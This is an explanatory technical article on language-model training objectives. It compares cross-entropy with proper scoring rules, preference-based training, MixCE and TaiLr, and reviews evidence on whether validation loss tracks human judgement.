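# Cheap training objectives for language models that follow human preferences better than cross-entropy

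## What cross-entropy rewards and what it costs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which is a formula that turns the model's predictions into a single number. Nearly all language models get most of their training from one loss, cross-entropy, which falls when the model gives higher probability to text that people wrote. Users, however, judge whether the model's own writing is any good. Researchers have proposed many objectives that aim more directly at that judgement. Some change one line of the loss formula, while others need a large budget for human ratings. All of them are measured against cross-entropy, because a developer who adopts another objective gives up one that is cheap and well understood.

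### From tokens to a loss

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) describes byte pair encoding, the usual way to build the vocabulary. It starts with the basic byte sequences of a text encoding, then repeatedly turns the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a large corpus into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Among the models tested in the paper, Phi 3.5 Mini has 32,064 tokens and Gemma 2 2B has 256,128.

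At every position, the network outputs one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, after the words "The food was", a model could put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" (example from Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*).

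Cross-entropy is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Many works call the same quantity negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the text is "The food was delicious." and the model, starting from "The", gives these (invented) probabilities to the tokens that follow:

| Actual next token | Probability | Minus log probability |
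|---|---|---|
| food | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The average of the last column, 2.13 nats, is the cross-entropy. Its exponential, 8.4, is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Both figures depend on how the vocabulary splits the text, so per-token comparisons make sense only between models that share a vocabulary.

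Developers pretrain a language model by minimising cross-entropy over a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the training on example responses, normally with the same loss. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

### What happens to a good synonym

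The effect of the loss on a model shows in its gradient, the direction in which each logit would have to move to raise the loss. Training moves the other way. Write z(j) for the logit of token j, p(j) for its probability, and a for the actual next token. Then the loss at one position is

loss = −log p(a) = −z(a) + log Σ exp z(j)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z(j) is exp z(j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just p(j). The first term adds −1, and only for the actual token. So the gradient is p(a) − 1 for the actual token and p(j) for every other one, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, also derive.

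If the training text continues "The food was" with "delicious", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.10, its logit gets an upward push of 0.90. If the model gave "tasty" 0.08 and "purple" 0.0001, each word's logit gets a downward push equal to its probability, so "tasty" is pushed down 800 times as hard as "purple". The formula doesn't account for meaning, so a synonym that would have served as well counts as an error, and a larger one than nonsense, because the model gave it a higher probability.

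Cross-entropy lowers the logit of "tasty" when a reviewer chose a synonym, but raises it when another reviewer writes "tasty". If a share q(j) of writers use token j in this context, the average gradient on its logit is p(j) − q(j), which is zero when the model's probability p(j) equals that share. Pretraining data contain many similar contexts, so the model's probability for "tasty" settles at the word's true frequency. An SFT set often has only one response per prompt, in which case only similar examples elsewhere in the set can raise that probability again.

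The penalty for an error therefore depends on frequency, not on how much the error matters to a reader. Stiennon and colleagues objected that maximum likelihood (training by cross-entropy) does not separate important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every human example, including the poor ones. Jiang and colleagues add that the loss treats a token that wrongly repeats an earlier one like any other incorrect token.

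### Other losses with the same optimum

Averaged over the data, cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. Average cross-entropy is therefore lowest only when the model predicts the true distribution of the next token in every context, which Saunshi and colleagues state as a proposition. A loss with this property is called strictly proper.

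The Brier and spherical scores are also proper losses. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest. The spherical score divides the probability of the actual token by the length of the whole probability vector. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recall a theorem that cross-entropy is the only proper loss, up to scaling and added terms that do not depend on the prediction, that uses only the probability of what actually occurred. Every other proper loss also needs the rest of the distribution, which is impossible to compute over whole texts because there are far too many of them. Shao and colleagues therefore apply the scores token by token, where the distribution has only as many entries as the vocabulary. *Continued Training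 of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text through continuous vectors.

Such a replacement can make a difference only when data is limited, the model can't represent every distribution, or training stops short of the optimum. Otherwise the optimum is the same. In practice, all three limits always apply. For example, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B produces some 256,000 logits from a vector of 2,304 numbers, and for models of this shape Saunshi and colleagues can guarantee a match with the true distribution only along as many directions as the vector has entries. Under these limits, different losses leave different errors. If the model gives the actual token a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy loss is 13.8 nats. At one in a billion it is 20.7, and it grows without limit as the probability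 falls, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 2. A model trained with cross-entropy must therefore give some probability to everything that might occur, while one trained with the Brier score can neglect rare tokens.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that different objectives can produce very different fits when a model cannot match the data exactly. They fitted a single Gaussian to data drawn from several. Minimising KL divergence, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, gave a wide curve that covered all the data but also much empty space. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gave a narrow curve on one cluster. All three measures would have led to the true distribution if the model had been able to represent it.

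Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with three strictly proper losses. Models trained with cross-entropy learned fastest and ended best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. This is partly because the Brier score multiplies the gradient on the actual token by its probability, p(a), so the gradient almost vanishes at the start of training, when every token has a tiny probability. The training settings also came from earlier work with cross-entropy, which favours cross-entropy in the comparison. In fine-tuning the order reversed. On English–German translation, LLaMA-7B scored 29.15 BLEU with the Brier score and 25.42 with cross-entropy. This is evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice, but BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, which is very different from measuring what readers prefer.

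Strict propriety also means that the expected loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its training text, whatever readers prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of a forum's answers to a certain question are curt and 30 per cent are careful, but nine readers in ten prefer the careful kind. Every strictly proper loss has its optimum at 70 per cent curt answers, because the text used to estimate the target contains no information about readers' preference. A loss that is not proper may sharpen the distribution toward common text, which helps where common text is also good. In this example it would do harm, since squaring the two shares and rescaling them raises the curt answers to 84 per cent. Limited capacity can also shift a model toward text that people happen to like, but the loss does not favour that text for being liked.

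Experiments show that what people write can differ from what they prefer. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges compared model summaries with summaries written by people. They preferred those from a model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, in 61 per cent of cases. A model ten times as large with SFT alone reached 43 per cent. Length explains some of the gain; controlling for it lowered the feedback models' figures by about five percentage points. These are models from 2020 on a narrow task, but the argument does not depend on their quality. To favour the preferred text, a developer needs information that the text does not contain, and can get it by scoring the training documents or by collecting judgements on responses.

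### Tracking preference as a measure and as a training signal

A loss can track human preference as a measure but not as a training signal, or the reverse. It tracks preference as a measure if lower values go with text or models that people prefer, and as a training signal if minimising it produces a model whose outputs people prefer.

Theis and colleagues show that a model can have a good loss and still produce mostly bad output. They mix an excellent model with noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are noise. The probability of any real example falls by at most a factor of 100, so the loss on that example rises by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. Their example concerned images, but the same arithmetic applies to text. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, 4.61 nats is 0.0046 per token, which raises perplexity by less than half a per cent. A model can also produce perfect samples and have a very high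 loss on anything new, if it only repeats stored training examples. The noise mixture is a weaker argument for a chatbot than for a model that writes from a blank page, because Theis and colleagues also show that the mixture samples almost entirely from the good model once it has real data to condition on. A long prompt provides such data.

How well a loss agrees with human judgement also depends on which models are compared. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which likelihood did go with how well samples fooled human observers, but they point out that every model in it had been optimised for likelihood. The pattern might not hold among models trained with different objectives. Something similar happened when Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with the Brier and spherical scores. BLEU rose while cross-entropy got markedly worse, so ranking the models by perplexity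 would have meant rejecting the one with the higher BLEU.

The same distinction applies to losses built on human judgements. Developers train a scoring model to predict which response people chose, but they care about the quality of the language model that later learns from those scores. Lambert calls this problem objective mismatch in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback.

### The vocabulary of judged responses

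In objectives that draw on judgements, a preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. Annotators may use a finer scale, of five or eight points for example, but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score responses. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by adding a layer that outputs one number to the fine-tuned language model. They trained it with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. This loss is also cross-entropy, applied to a choice between two responses instead of among tokens.

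A reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, used as the baseline for measuring changes in probability. In the same study, a penalty lowered the reward as the trained model's probability for its own summary rose above the reference model's. This kept the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from.

A rollout is a continuation or response sampled from the model during training. Online training uses rollouts from the current model, while offline training uses a fixed set of responses.

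### Counting the cost

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass, which computes the predictions, takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 4N, because each layer needs one matrix multiplication as large as the forward one for the gradient on its inputs and another for the gradient on its weights (*TESSERA v2*, 2026). A training step with cross-entropy therefore takes about 6N operations per token. This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still describes the figures of 2 and 4 as the usual convention.

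The 6N rule leaves out two kinds of computation. The first is attention, the operation by which each position draws on earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, and a matching derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code, give the ratio of attention computation to 6N as the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. For a width of 4,096, that is 8 per cent at 4,096 tokens and 67 per cent at 32,768. The second is the layer that produces the logits, which is left out because Kaplan and colleagues exclude vocabulary parameters from N. In Gemma 2 2B this layer has about 590 million weights, too many to ignore in a model of that size.

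Other objectives add to the 6N:

| Addition | Operations per token | Further cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference model of equal size | 2N | A second set of weights in memory |
| Rollout | 2N | Sampling goes one token at a time |
| Scoring model with M parameters | 2M | Its weights, and the labels to train it |
| Critic with M parameters, trained alongside | 6M | Its weights, gradients and optimiser state |

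The critic, or value model, predicts the eventual reward at each token. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model, a critic and a language model of equal size. By this count, including the reference model and sampling, each generated token takes 18N operations, three times as many as in a cross-entropy step, even if training passes over each rollout only once. The layers that output scores add little compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the one in a reward model at two operations per unit of width, once per response.

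Operation counts understate the time rollouts take. The model processes all positions of a text at once in ordinary training, but it must generate a response token by token, which generally uses the hardware less efficiently. Published totals may also lack a separate term for sampling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for example, counts 6N operations for each token processed. Running a reference model takes less compute than the table suggests when the responses are fixed, because its outputs can be computed in one pass over the data, stored, and reused throughout training.

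Changing the formula of a token-level loss adds very little arithmetic. A few extra operations for each of 256,000 vocabulary entries come to about a million per token, compared with some 12 billion per token to train a model with 2 billion parameters. Computing the loss does take a lot of memory, because the standard method stores a logit for each vocabulary entry at every token in the batch. For 8,192 tokens and the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, that makes 2.1 billion numbers, and Wijmans and colleagues measured a peak of 24 GB for computing the loss alone. In their setup, these stored values took 89 per cent of all training memory for that model, 65 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 40 per cent for Phi 3.5 Mini.

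Their remedy works because cross-entropy needs only the logit of the actual token and one sum over the vocabulary. Their program computes logits in small blocks, adds them to the running sum and discards them, which cuts the memory needed from 24 GB to 1 MB. For the gradient, it skips blocks in which every probability is below 1/4096, where the downward push is too small to register in the number format. Computing the loss and gradient together took 145 milliseconds, against 143 for the fastest alternative, which needed 16 GB. In pretraining, skipping blocks left rare tokens without their gradient and hurt perplexity, but a slower variant fixed this. The same method could work for the Brier score, since its sum of squared probabilities can also be computed block by block, but someone has to write the program. Until then, a new loss may run into a memory limit that an optimised cross-entropy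 avoids.

Human labels do not fit on this scale. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, and even with close supervision their labellers agreed with the researchers only 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about 500,000 dollars, with much of the first batches discarded.

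## How well cross-entropy tracks human judgement

Before adding a reference model, rollouts or labels, a developer should check whether cross-entropy is misleading for their models. The usual measure is validation loss, which is cross-entropy on text held out of training. If the models with lower validation loss also write the responses that people prefer, the developer can keep choosing models by loss, which takes one forward pass over a fixed set of texts. Published results conflict on whether they do, and depend heavily on which models the researchers compared.

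### A close fit among chatbots trained from scratch

The strongest evidence for cross-entropy comes from Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They trained Google's chatbot Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations to minimise perplexity. They built versions that differed in the number of layers and attention heads, the type of network, the number of training steps, and whether the targets were actual tokens or another model's probabilities. They then compared each version's perplexity on test conversations with the judgements of crowd workers.

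The workers decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. Each version's score was the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies. In a fixed test, five workers labelled each reply to 1,477 short conversations. In an interactive test, workers held 100 free conversations with each version. A linear fit on perplexity explained 94 per cent of the variance in the fixed scores and 93 per cent in the interactive scores. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 per cent in the interactive test, compared with 86 per cent for people.

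The design made a close fit likely. All the versions learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. They also all learned by predicting text, and Theis and colleagues objected to an earlier study for the same reason. In their account of the experiment, Adiwardana and colleagues don't say how many versions there were, and a close fit means less if it rests on few points. The workers checked for basic coherence in small talk rather than saying which of two replies they preferred, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. A current chatbot would probably pass both questions nearly every time, so the ratings would hardly distinguish between good models.

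The score also depended on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, even though the network and its perplexity stayed the same. For the main results, Adiwardana and colleagues sampled 20 replies and kept the most probable one, which scored about 10 points more than a single sample. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens, at a slightly higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common), raised the interactive score from 72 to 74 per cent. Adding a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79 per cent.

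### Fine-tuning past the lowest loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, or pass over the data, but that further epochs improved both their reward-model scores and their human ratings. OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with example responses. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations, comparisons and main evaluations. Because more training improved the ratings despite the overfitting, the researchers chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

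This is direct evidence about human preference, but the paper gives it in one sentence, without numbers. It doesn't report the size of the gain or the epoch at which the gain ended. Individual judgements were also noisy, since the contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 selected examples. As training went on, the quality of the model's responses rose, and so did its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers saw similar trends in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data.

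The quality scores in that plot came from ChatGPT, acting as an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a person). The section on fair comparisons covers how reliable such judges are. ChatGPT graded each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and was told to give a 6 only to responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in format. Also, perplexity was measured on Stack Exchange answers, but quality was measured on a broader set of prompts.

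Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading the model's responses to 50 prompts. Crowd workers rated the chosen model's responses equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent of cases.

### Recent evidence from task success

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models, though it measures correct answers instead of preference. Researchers at Stanford and New York University trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using complete demonstrations from a stronger model for them to imitate. Validation loss on demonstrations for 818 other tasks reached its minimum after about one epoch and then rose. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the first epoch's checkpoint had the lowest loss, but the most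 successful checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. In one seven-epoch run, success rose from 45.4 per cent after the first epoch to 52.1 per cent after the sixth.

These losses are somewhat too large, because the best checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same 3,000 questions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) avoided this in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and testing them on another. Their main collection had 75 SFT runs, mostly on mathematics, with models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the same run (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 1.32).

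Choosing the checkpoint whose generated answers to the validation questions were most accurate worked better than choosing by loss, with an advantage of 0.71 points over 60 mathematical runs. But the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Twelve new runs on common-sense questions gave a similar result. In the mathematical runs, going from 32 validation examples to about 300 improved loss-based selection by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.32 for selection by generated answers, so noise in the loss estimate can't be the main problem there.

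Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra work, and it would have worked well in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, where the last epoch came within 1.2 points of the best one in all twelve runs on full demonstrations. However, choosing by loss does not always do harm. In a further test by Chang and colleagues, with 1,024 validation questions and 12 runs, the checkpoint chosen by loss was only 0.10 points behind the last, with an interval from about one point worse to more than one point better.

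### How loss can rise while responses improve

Chang and colleagues did not look for the cause. One possible explanation is that cross-entropy heavily penalises confident errors. For example, two hypothetical models could be scored on the same ten tokens of held-out text. Model A gives every actual token a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 0.69 nats. Model B gives nine of them 0.8 and the tenth 0.001, and that single confident error raises its cross-entropy to 0.89. Yet sampling from B at each position reproduces the actual token 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for A.

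Repeated passes over a small SFT set can push a model from A towards B, since each pass makes it more confident. The confident error might be an acceptable synonym, which does readers no harm, or a fact that the model now gets wrong every time. A developer can check which it is by reading the held-out tokens that account for most of the increase in loss.

### Probable text and good text

Validation loss measures the probability a model gives to text people wrote, which is a separate matter from whether the model's own outputs are better when they are more probable. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, review studies which found that quality rises with probability up to a point near the average log probability of human-written text, then falls. These studies qualified the traditional reasoning that a model trained on human text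 gives high probability to human-like text, so a probable response should be a good one.

The Meena experiments show both halves of this curve. Keeping the most probable of 20 replies improved the score, but keeping the most probable of 400 made the replies less sensible. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, which looks for the most probable reply overall. With beam search, the model produced several near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." when asked why it liked the ocean.

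The perplexity of generated text is a poor measure of how well it reads. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity with a separate model and found that repetition and sentence length skewed the scores. The share of distinct words in a text agreed more closely than perplexity with an LLM judge's fluency ratings.

Preference training changes the relation again. Tan and colleagues start from a formula for the ideal result of training a model p on a reward r:

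p₊(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a whole response, p₊ is the new model, β controls how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over many responses sampled from p₊ gives

average log p(y) + average r(y)/β = average log p₊(y) + log Z

The right-hand side is almost constant, because Z is fixed and the average log probability of a large sample under the distribution it came from is close to minus that distribution's entropy. If one large set of responses from the new model has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average log probability under the original model. With β at 0.5, for instance, one extra point of average reward goes with a drop of 2 nats in average log probability.

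Tan and colleagues also report this trade-off in openly available models trained on human feedback, where changing the sampling settings moves the outputs along the line. The trade-off holds for averages over large sets, so the less probable of two responses is not necessarily the better one. The score r comes from a reward model, which only approximates what people want.

The formula also shows that preference training can raise validation loss even as it produces answers that readers prefer. In the forum from the previous section, 30 per cent of answers are careful, and nine in ten readers prefer them. Suppose a model gives careful answers at exactly that rate, and preference training then raises its rate to 90 per cent while changing nothing else. On the forum's own text, the cross-entropy of the choice between curt and careful answers rises from 0.61 to 1.64 nats. Readers comparing an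 answer from before the training with one from after it would prefer the later one 74 per cent of the time, if they split evenly between answers of the same kind. In answers of 200 tokens, the added loss is only 0.005 nats per token, which ordinary differences between checkpoints could hide.

### Whether the findings conflict

The results are consistent if loss ranks pretrained models well but fine-tuned checkpoints badly. The Meena versions differed mainly in how well they had learned the same body of text, and a model that has learned it better predicts more accurately and makes fewer mistakes that people notice. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. If so, SFT on a small dataset adds little knowledge, and late checkpoints differ mostly in manner and confidence. Per-token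 loss reflects manner only weakly, as the forum example shows, and it can penalise confidence heavily, as it does with models A and B.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its two halves is uneven. The claim about pretrained models rests here on one 2020 study that used coherence ratings. It also holds only if the models share their training data, vocabulary and objective. Shao and colleagues' translation results showed this for the objective. Several studies cover fine-tuned checkpoints, and they use much newer models, but only the InstructGPT researchers report human ratings for longer and shorter training.

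Repetition alone does not explain why loss tracked human judgement for Meena but not for the fine-tuned models. The best Meena model made 164 passes over its data, far more than any of the fine-tuned models, but its training set had 61 billion tokens and LIMA's had about 750,000. None of these experiments varied training set size and number of passes separately while people judged the outputs, so it remains unknown at what point loss stops being a safe guide.

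Loss is a reasonable way to choose between pretraining runs that share data, vocabulary and objective. In SFT it remains useful for spotting a broken run, but developers should choose checkpoints by judging their responses. A developer who can't have responses judged should keep the last checkpoint of a planned schedule, although the evidence for this default comes from task accuracy rather than human judgement.

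### Testing a run of checkpoints

The following figures are invented. A developer saves five checkpoints during SFT and measures the validation loss of each. People then compare each checkpoint's responses with those of one fixed model. The checkpoint's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its response.

| Checkpoint | Validation loss | Rank by loss | Win rate | Rank by win rate | Squared difference in rank |
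|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 3 | 42% | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1 | 47% | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 51% | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 4 | 54% | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 5 | 55% | 1 | 16 |

The Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The squared differences in rank sum to 34, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 34)/(5 × 24) = −0.7. The second checkpoint has the lowest loss, but people prefer the last one, which is 8 points better.

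The 8 points matter more than the correlation, because with only five checkpoints, about 12 per cent of random orderings would give a correlation of −0.7 or lower. If each win rate comes from 500 independent comparisons, its standard error is about 2.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish the last checkpoint from the first two but not from the third or fourth.

The developer should then compare the second and last checkpoints again on new prompts. When Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of their test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

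Even a confirmed gap would not show that the training objective has failed. All five checkpoints came from minimising cross-entropy on the training responses, and the win rate rose throughout, so this training kept improving the model's responses after validation loss had stopped tracking the improvement. The case for another objective would be stronger if the win rate levelled off while people still clearly preferred the example responses to the model's.

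## Changing the distance between model and human text

A developer who has ordinary text but no ratings can still change how the loss measures the gap between the model's distribution and the text's. Three methods from 2023, MixCE, TaiLr and EMO, do this for models that predict one token at a time. All three address the same criticism of cross-entropy, that it penalises a model heavily for missing something people wrote but only lightly for producing something nobody would write.

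### Forward and reverse divergence

Suppose people continue a prompt in only two ways, equally often, and a third possible continuation is nonsense. Model A writes the nonsense continuation 20% of the time. Model B never writes it, but nearly always writes the first continuation.

| | First | Second | Nonsense | Cross-entropy | Reverse divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
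| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 | infinite | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.4 |

Model A has the lower cross-entropy, although a fifth of its output is text no person would write. Forward divergence, the KL divergence from human text to the model, ranks the models the same way because it equals cross-entropy minus a constant (here 0.69). It averages only over text that people write, so the nonsense adds no term to the sum. The nonsense raises A's divergence only indirectly, by taking 0.2 of the probability from the other two continuations.

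Reverse divergence is the average of log p − log q over the model's own output, where p is the model's probability for a continuation and q is the share of people who write it. A's reverse divergence is infinite because A sometimes produces the nonsense, for which q is zero. B's is only 0.37 because the continuation it underweights rarely appears in its output and so adds little to the average.

Reverse cross-entropy keeps only the second part, the average of −log q over the model's output. It doesn't penalize narrowness in this example, so Model B, a perfect model and a model that always writes the first continuation all score 0.69. If people used one continuation more often than the other, a model that always wrote the more common one would have the lowest reverse cross-entropy.

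Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them match. Like cross-entropy, it ranks A ahead of B, but it never exceeds 1.

### What MAUVE measures

Most tests of these methods use MAUVE, an automatic score of how close a set of model texts is to a set of human texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to measure both kinds of error, which are model text that people would not write and human text that the model cannot produce. Forward and reverse divergence measure these errors too, but either can be infinite, so MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. With an even mixture, A's reverse error in the example falls from infinity to 0.04, and its forward error is 0.11. B's reverse error is 0.12 and its forward error is 0.09. Varying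 the proportions of the mixture traces a curve, and the score is the area under it. The score reaches 1 only when the distributions are identical.

The program estimates MAUVE from samples because it can't sum over all possible texts. A separate language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the human and model vectors together into groups. The program then compares the share of human texts in each group with the share of model texts. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 model texts per task and report that MAUVE agreed with human quality judgements better than earlier measures of this kind.

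Like cross-entropy, however, MAUVE takes human text as the standard, so a model that wrote better answers than people usually do would score lower for it. MAUVE is also sensitive to trivial differences. *MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a line break to the end of every text in a set brought the set's MAUVE score against the original below 0.01.

### MixCE

MixCE adds the two cross-entropies, with a setting η (eta) between 0 and 1 to balance them:

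loss = −η Σ q(x) log p(x) − (1 − η) Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here x is a whole text. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy, which a developer can estimate from training text. The second requires q(x), the unknown probability that people write a given text. Zhang and colleagues reach a usable form in three steps.

They first replace log q(x) with q(x), which turns the second sum into Σ p(x) q(x). This is the probability that a text from the model and a text from a person are identical. Because the product is symmetric, the sum is also the average of p(x) over human texts. The training set supplies those texts, so q(x) no longer has to be known.

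The gradient of p(x) is p(x) times the gradient of log p(x), so each training text's ordinary cross-entropy gradient is multiplied by the model's probability for that text.

That probability is too small to use. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the last step, Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability instead. With the cross-entropy share added back, the loss on the actual next token a is

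−w log p(a), with w = η + (1 − η) p(a)

where the weight w counts as a constant when the program computes gradients.

The final loss keeps little of the reverse cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first step turns it into a different objective, expected accuracy, and they call the last step a rough approximation. That objective has no infinite penalty for nonsense, because a text with q(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Expected accuracy is 0.40 for model A and 0.50 for model B, where higher is better, so B is still ahead, but only slightly. The final loss is ordinary cross-entropy with more weight on tokens the model already expected, and it doesn't use the model's own output.

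Zhang and colleagues defend this self-reinforcement with measurements on GPT-2 large, which gave human text a higher average probability than its own samples. Making probable tokens even more probable should therefore move the model towards human text. Too much self-reinforcement leads to the repetitive text that a model produces when it always picks its most probable token, so the cross-entropy share is necessary.

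They also tested how much of the benefit is lost to the approximations, using an artificial language in which each word depends only on the one before, so that q was known. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and word frequencies from web text, training with cross-entropy left an average error of 0.0810 in the learned probabilities, measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence. MixCE with the true q reduced the error to 0.0744. The practical form reduced it to 0.0794, about a quarter of the improvement achieved with the true q.

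### TaiLr

*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem of noisy training data. The cross-entropy gradient for a training text x is the gradient of the model's probability p(x), divided by p(x). If the model gives a corrupted text a probability of one in a million, this division multiplies the gradient of p(x) by a million. Total variation distance divides by the text's true frequency q(x) instead, and its gradient is zero once p(x) exceeds q(x). If the corrupted text makes up a thousandth of the data, its gradient is a thousand times smaller than under cross-entropy.

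The distance applies to whole texts and depends on the unknown q, so Ji and colleagues also need approximations. They prove that the distance between whole texts is at most the sum of the distances at each token, averaged over human text, which allows training token by token. They then replace the unknown distribution of the next token with one that puts all probability on the actual token, a. The distance at that token is then 1 − p(a), and its average over the data is an upper bound on the true distance.

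The bound has a different optimum from the distance itself. Averaged over the data, it equals 1 − Σ p(j) q(j), which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common token. It is also a noisy estimate when many tokens could follow. Ji and colleagues reduce the noise by mixing the single actual token with the model's own prediction, in proportions γ (gamma) and 1 − γ. This target gives the actual token a probability of γ + (1 − γ) p(a), which takes the place of q as the divisor in the gradient. The loss becomes

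−w log p(a), with w = p(a) / (γ + (1 − γ) p(a))

where w again counts as a constant. When γ is 0, the weight is always 1 and the loss is cross-entropy. When γ is 1, the weight is p(a), the same as MixCE with η at 0. For small values, γ is roughly the probability at which a token's weight drops to a half.

| Model's probability for the actual token | MixCE weight (η = 0.1) | TaiLr weight (γ = 0.1) |
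|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

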